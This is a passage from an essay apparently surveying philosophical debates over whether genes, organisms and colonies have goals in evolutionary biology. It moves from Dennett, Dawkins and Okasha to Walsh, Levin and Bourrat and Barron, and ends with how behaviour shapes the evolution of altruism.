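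Dennett thought that this kind of predictive success is all that ever justifies saying that something has wants, and that the preferences of a thermostat and a person differ only in complexity. But a successful prediction does not show what produced the behaviour. A wasp that simply lays more sons when she detects signs of an earlier visitor would do the same thing without representing grandchildren. Treating an animal as a rational agent trying to reproduce works because selection often favours what such an agent would choose. It works equally well whether or not the animal has a mind, so it cannot show that the wasp has an intention.

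### The quarrel over the selfish gene

Dawkins reasoned similarly about genes, which have no minds and no behaviour in the ordinary sense. In 1979 the philosopher Mary Midgley attacked him in *Gene-juggling*, writing that genes can no more be selfish than "atoms can be jealous". She complained that *The Selfish Gene* had confused people, including the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who welcomed it as biological support for egoism.

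Dawkins answered in *In defence of selfish genes* (1981) that he had defined "selfish" by its effects on survival and had explicitly excluded motives. He argued that a critic who dislikes a definition cannot substitute her own and then call the result nonsense, and noted that physicists say some particles have "charm". He added that he would have to be much more careful with the phrase "selfish elephant", presumably because an elephant might really have selfish motives. *Misunderstanding Richard Dawkins* later took his side. In *Selfish Genes and Social Darwinism* (1983), Midgley apologised for her impatient tone but kept her basic objections.

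Midgley was right to worry about the word "selfish", although Dawkins was right about its definition. Calling a property of particles "charm" doesn't lead people to think particles are charming, but many readers did conclude that selfish genes make selfish people. Dawkins had encouraged them by writing in his first chapter that "we are born selfish". In the 2006 edition he disowned that sentence and asked readers to delete it mentally.

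### Okasha's condition

In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha tried to establish when biologists are justified in talking about agents. He distinguished between treating something that evolved as the agent, such as a cactus that grows spines to protect itself, and treating natural selection as the agent, a Mother Nature who picks the best designs. Okasha would give up the Mother Nature metaphor because it suggests that selection aims at ever fitter organisms, when selection can lower average fitness. Veit agrees in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy* (2021), but the philosopher Hannah Rubin has defended the metaphor.

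Okasha accepts describing the cactus as an agent on one main condition, which he calls unity of purpose. An organism's traits must have evolved because they contribute to "a single overall goal", the organism's fitness. If they evolved for conflicting ends, no single aim could explain what the organism does.

Genes in the same body can create such a conflict. Many plants make both pollen and seeds, but the genes in their mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy, usually reach the next generation only through seeds. Suppose an ordinary plant makes 100 seeds and its pollen fertilises another 100 on other plants. A mitochondrial variant stops the plant making pollen, and the resources this saves let it make 110 seeds. The variant reaches 110 offspring instead of 100, so it spreads. A gene in the cell nucleus passes to half the offspring from seeds and half the offspring from pollen,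 so it reaches 50 + 50 = 100 offspring in the ordinary plant but only 55 in the plant without pollen. Selection on nuclear genes therefore favours variants that restore the pollen, and botanists have found such variants in many species.

There is no single answer to whether the plant is "trying" to make pollen. Okasha concludes that male sterility cannot be the plant's goal, though we can treat it as a goal of the mitochondrial genes. Most organisms come much closer to having a single goal, because most of their genes have an equal chance of getting into each egg or sperm and so gain only when the whole organism reproduces. Cheating genes such as *t* are exceptions. Groups have a single goal less often. In *Melipona* stingless bees, for example, far more larvae develop into queens than the colony can use, and workers kill the surplus.

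The philosopher Robert Wilson, in a review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, doubts that we can use the condition to decide when to treat an organism's genes, rather than the organism itself, as agents. He argues that people have conflicting motives and are still agents, so unity must be a matter of degree, and we could just as well say that the plant tolerates its sterility. He also raises the case of the red fire ant, in which workers with one variant of a gene kill queens that lack it, probably recognising them by smell. This looks like a real version of Dawkins's green beard. A biologist could say that the gene is eliminating its rival, but whole ants do the killing, so the ants could equally be the agents.

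Wilson is right that there is no sharp boundary. But we could say that a plant "tolerates" its genes whatever they did to it, so the description predicts nothing. In the fire ants, by contrast, looking at the gene explains why a worker's choice of victim depends on one small part of the genome and not on kinship in general.

### Darwinian paranoia

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith considers agent talk "something of a trap". In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), he granted that it can help biologists think but warned that it is hard to stop. He used Richard Francis's phrase "Darwinian paranoia" for the tendency to see reasons, plots and strategies behind every evolutionary outcome. People used to such explanations will replace one supposed agenda with another before they accept that there is none.

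He also argued that agent talk distorts theory by making it seem that evolution needs something that persists, when it does not. Evolution requires parents whose offspring resemble them in ways that affect reproduction, and the offspring can be entirely new things. But an agent that pursues a goal over thousands of generations has to last that long. Organisms die, while genes persist as copies, so anyone who imagines evolution as a contest between agents will tend to conclude that genes are the true contestants.

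Dennett replied in 2011 that he had expected the book to give many examples of biologists misled by agent talk and had found none. Veit set out to supply some, and his main example is research on the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. When it grows in a beaker of broth, mutants arise that make a kind of glue. These sticky cells form a mat at the surface, where there is more oxygen. New mutants then arise that make no glue but still benefit from the oxygen, and they multiply until the mat collapses.

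Biologists called these later mutants cheats and saw them as a problem that the first many-celled organisms had to overcome. In 2010 Paul Rainey and Benjamin Kerr suggested that the cheats might have been part of the solution, because loose cells can leave a doomed mat and start new ones, much as eggs and sperm leave a body. Katrin Hammerschmidt and colleagues tested this in 2014. Groups whose life cycle used the cheats evolved higher fitness than groups in a treatment that eliminated the cheats.

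Veit argues that the word "cheat" made this possibility hard to see, and the biologist Corina Tarnita recommends "producers" and "non-producers" instead. The neutral terms are better, but Rainey and Kerr had the idea while using the word themselves, in a paper titled "Cheats as first propagules", and nobody has shown that it prevented anyone else from having it. Bourrat and Barron (2026) give a clearer example in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*. Biologists once thought that a worker bee's role was to serve the queen, which obscured how far the workers collectively control her.

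### Is there anything left for agency to explain?

People readily see things as agents. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed viewers a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box, and most viewers described characters with motives. James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne cite the film in *Biological agency* (2025), a detailed attack on the claim that all organisms are agents. In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, Ball answers that the viewers detected real agency but wrongly attributed it to the shapes, since Heider and Simmel had designed the movements to suggest a story. This is true of the film, but the reply doesn't carry over to bacteria, because nobody designed their movements.

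DiFrisco and Gawne's most important argument is that we cannot identify a goal from behaviour alone. If a stem cell fails to develop and dies, its behaviour does not tell us whether death was its goal. We cannot define a goal as the state that a system reliably reaches, because animals reliably die, and death is not usually thought to be their goal. We also cannot infer a goal from what looks good for the animal. Males of the small marsupial *Antechinus* mate so frantically that they fall ill and die soon afterwards, and we could tell whether this is adaptive only by counting their offspring.

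They conclude that goal-directedness is either adaptation, which selection explains, or the pursuit of goals that an animal represents in its mind, which perhaps very few species can do. A general notion of agency explains nothing further. Saying that a wound heals because the body has the goal of healing does not explain how it heals or why it sometimes fails to.

Ball replies that agency, like photosynthesis, is something to be explained and does not compete with natural selection. Ball is right that selection can explain why hares run from foxes but not why a particular hare turned left. But neuroscientists already study how animals make such decisions, and it is fair to ask what they would do differently if they called the subject agency. Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026) put a similar question to the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell, who believes all living things can act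 as causes in their own right. He called it "a really key question", and the essay concedes that no proper theory of agency exists yet.

### Organisms with goals of their own

The philosopher Denis Walsh holds that organisms have goals whether or not it is useful to describe them that way. As Riccardo Cuciniello (2026) explains in *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?*, Walsh thinks a system has a goal if it would reach the same end by different means in different circumstances. The goal then helps explain the means, because a system with another goal would have done something else.

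In 1942 the anatomist E. J. Slijper described a goat whose forelegs had not developed properly. It hopped on its hind legs, and its bones and muscles grew into unusual shapes that suited hopping, even though selection had never favoured two-legged goats. In 2022 Walsh, Sonia Sultan and Armin Moczek argued that gene-centred approaches do not fully explain how bodies take shape or where new traits come from.

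A defender of selection can answer that goats whose bones and muscles strengthened under strain left more descendants, and that the same responses reshaped this goat. Walsh can accept this and still say that it omits what the changes had in common, which is that they let the goat move around. The two explanations seem compatible. *Forces, friction and fractionation*, a review of Walsh's 2015 book, finds his picture of organisms consistent with existing research, which suggests that biologists could adopt it without changing many experiments.

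In *Was the Watchmaker Blind?*, Noble and Noble (2017) go further and argue that organisms partly direct evolution, though they agree that it has no foresight. They say standard theory leaves this out by treating all mutation as blind. Their main example is the immune system. When a new infection arrives, certain immune cells mutate one small region of their antibody genes up to a million times faster than normal. Cells whose antibodies fit the pathogen multiply, and the others die.

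The body directs this process in that it controls when and where the mutations happen. But which mutations occur within the region is a matter of chance, and selection among the cells determines which ones multiply. Noble and Noble also accept that the mechanism evolved by natural selection. Most importantly, the successful antibody genes are in body cells, so they die with the animal. The example is therefore much better evidence that there are goals within organisms than that organisms direct the evolution of their species.

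According to the organisational account, an organism's goals come from the way it keeps itself going. Its supporters start from Immanuel Kant's description of an organism as "both cause and effect of itself". A heart pumps blood around the body, and the blood feeds the heart muscle, so each helps to maintain the other. On this view, a system whose parts all depend on one another like this has the goal of continuing to exist, and a part's function is what it contributes to that goal. Supporters hold that selection theory does not explain what makes an organism purposive now, because an organism built in a laboratory yesterday would have no history of selection but would still have to keep itself alive.

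A candle flame also sustains itself, by melting the wax it burns, so supporters have to add that the system must contain several different parts that maintain one another. Self-sacrifice is harder to accommodate, because a bacterium that bursts, or a pupa whose scent brings workers to kill it, brings about its own death. Supporters could treat the colony as the system that maintains itself, but they would then need a reason to expect a pupa to serve the colony, and the obvious one is that selection favoured pupae that helped their relatives. Riccardo Cuciniello similarly finds that the simplest version of the account is compatible with ordinary mechanisms but reduces purpose to staying alive, while a version that also covers growth and change is harder to reconcile with those mechanisms.

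Levin and Resnik (2026), in *Mind Everywhere*, apply the term "agent" most broadly, to any system that can promote its goals, including a thermostat. They define intelligence as the capacity to reach a goal by different means. In their view, evolutionary history explains why groups of cells have this capacity, but not how the cells store and use information about the body they are building. They think a researcher who understood this could prompt the cells instead of managing each one, and they cite an experiment in which a 24-hour treatment started a year and a half of leg regrowth in frogs.

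Levin and Resnik propose that efficient control of this kind shows when it is right to describe something in terms of goals. In the frogs, a small prompt can trigger a lot of organised activity. But pressing the button on a washing machine does this too, and the machine does not have the goal of cleaning clothes.

### What evidence would tell real goals from apparent ones

Walsh's view and Dennett's both lead us to expect a hare to run from a fox, so watching one run does not help us choose between them. Flexible behaviour does not settle the matter either, because selection can favour flexible responses. In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda suggests that a scientific account of agency should locate agency among the causes of behaviour and explain something that cannot be explained without it.

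The best evidence for calling an organism an agent would be a state inside it that specifies the outcome. A thermostat's setting is such a state. If we turn the dial, the heating and the cooling both work towards the new temperature by different means. An experiment with flatworms, which can regrow a whole body from a piece, provides something close to this evidence. In 2017 Fallon Durant, Levin and colleagues briefly disrupted the electrical links between cells in pieces of worm. Some pieces regrew with a head at each end, while others looked normal. When the team later cut the normal-looking worms again in plain water, about a quarter of them regrew with two heads.

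Those worms must have carried a lasting change that affected what they would build next. Levin can call this change a stored target, while DiFrisco and Gawne can call it a switch with two stable positions, like the one that lets *E. coli* change from digesting one sugar to another. To show that it was a target, researchers would need to alter it in detail and find that the body changed to match, even when the cells had to reach that form by different routes.

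No such experiment could decide every version of the dispute. Levin and Resnik write that a goal exists whenever the tools of goal-based science give good prediction and control, and that detecting agency depends on the observer. This is very close to Dennett's intentional stance, and Dennett wrote an essay with Levin in 2020. Someone who says that a bacterium only behaves as if it had goals can accept everything in the organisational account about how the bacterium maintains itself, and disagree with the account's supporters only about what should be called a goal.

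### Two questions instead of one

Bourrat and Barron propose a thought experiment for testing whether something is a candidate for having goals, without deciding what really has them. They imagine moving it to a random place within its normal surroundings. If it can keep itself going and reproduce there, it is a candidate. If it survives only when somebody puts it back in exactly the right position, it is part of something else, and any goals belong to the larger system.

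Their other question is whether describing something as having a goal improves the explanation. It can do so even for things that are not candidates. A heart is not a candidate, because it cannot survive on its own, but it is often enough to say that the heart is for pumping blood, since a full account of how it works would fill a book. The table applies both questions to the main entities in the evolution of helping.

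| | When moved within its normal surroundings | Candidate for goals? | What goal talk adds, and what it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human gene | Is not copied, and may break down | No | Explains briefly why variants such as *t* spread; hides that genes do nothing alone |
| A free-living bacterium | Feeds and divides | Yes | "Fights back" sums up the bursting; hides that any DNA damage can trigger it |
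| A worker ant | Lives for a time but leaves no offspring | Unclear | Suggests what to test in a rescue; hides how much depends on scent |
| An ant colony | Carries on and produces new queens and males | Yes | Explains why workers kill infected pupae; hides conflicts between queen and workers |

Whether something passes the test depends on its surroundings. Some stretches of DNA, called autonomous retrotransposons, carry instructions for the enzymes that copy them to new places in the genome, so they pass within a cell, although ordinary genes do not. Among cells, an amoeba in the soil passes, but a long motor neuron from a large animal does not.

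The worker ant reveals a weakness in Bourrat and Barron's test. They treat most organisms as candidates for having goals, but a sterile worker cannot reproduce in any environment. If that disqualifies it, then a bacterium is a better candidate than an ant that bites through the thread holding its nestmate. The test is good at identifying what can live independently, but that is not the same as having goals. Bourrat and Barron also consider only the goals of surviving and reproducing, so their test could not detect a wish to help. The test is mainly valuable for showing that even if it is useful to describe genes as having goals, this is not evidence that they have them.

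### Whether goals matter to the evolution of altruism

None of these views requires intention for altruism to evolve. For Dennett and Okasha, an agent's behaviour need only fit a goal. Sultan says that the agency she and Walsh describe expresses "neither conscious desire nor intentionality", and the organisational account requires only that an agent maintain itself.

Levin and Resnik's definition is so broad that the food-sharing robots might count as simple agents with the goal of bringing food to the wall. But they could not detect any benefit to other robots, so helping was not one of their goals, yet it still evolved.

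Real goals can still affect what selection favours later. Quanta Magazine reports that animals face new selection pressures when they try a new food or move to a new habitat, which biologists call behavioural drive. In the related Baldwin effect, described by the psychologist James Mark Baldwin in 1896, animals first learn a useful behaviour, and selection then favours variants that make it easier to learn, until it may be largely inborn.

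Altruism could evolve in this way without any animal aiming at it, because choices made for other reasons can change the conditions under which selection acts. Suppose young birds begin to settle near their parents because the food there is good, and this raises the average relatedness of neighbours from 0.1 to 0.5. Selection used to oppose help that reduces the helper's offspring by 1 and gives a neighbour 3 more, but by Hamilton's rule such help can now spread, unless competition between relatives cancels the benefit.

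Behaviour can also weaken selection. A lizard that moves into the sun whenever it is cold gains little from genetic variants that would help its body work in the cold. DiFrisco and Gawne could accept all of this without calling it agency, since it requires only that behaviour changes an animal's circumstances. The animal need not foresee the result, and usually could not. When people began to keep cattle for milk, variants that let adults digest milk sugar spread among their descendants, although the first herders wanted the milk and did not know that genes existed.
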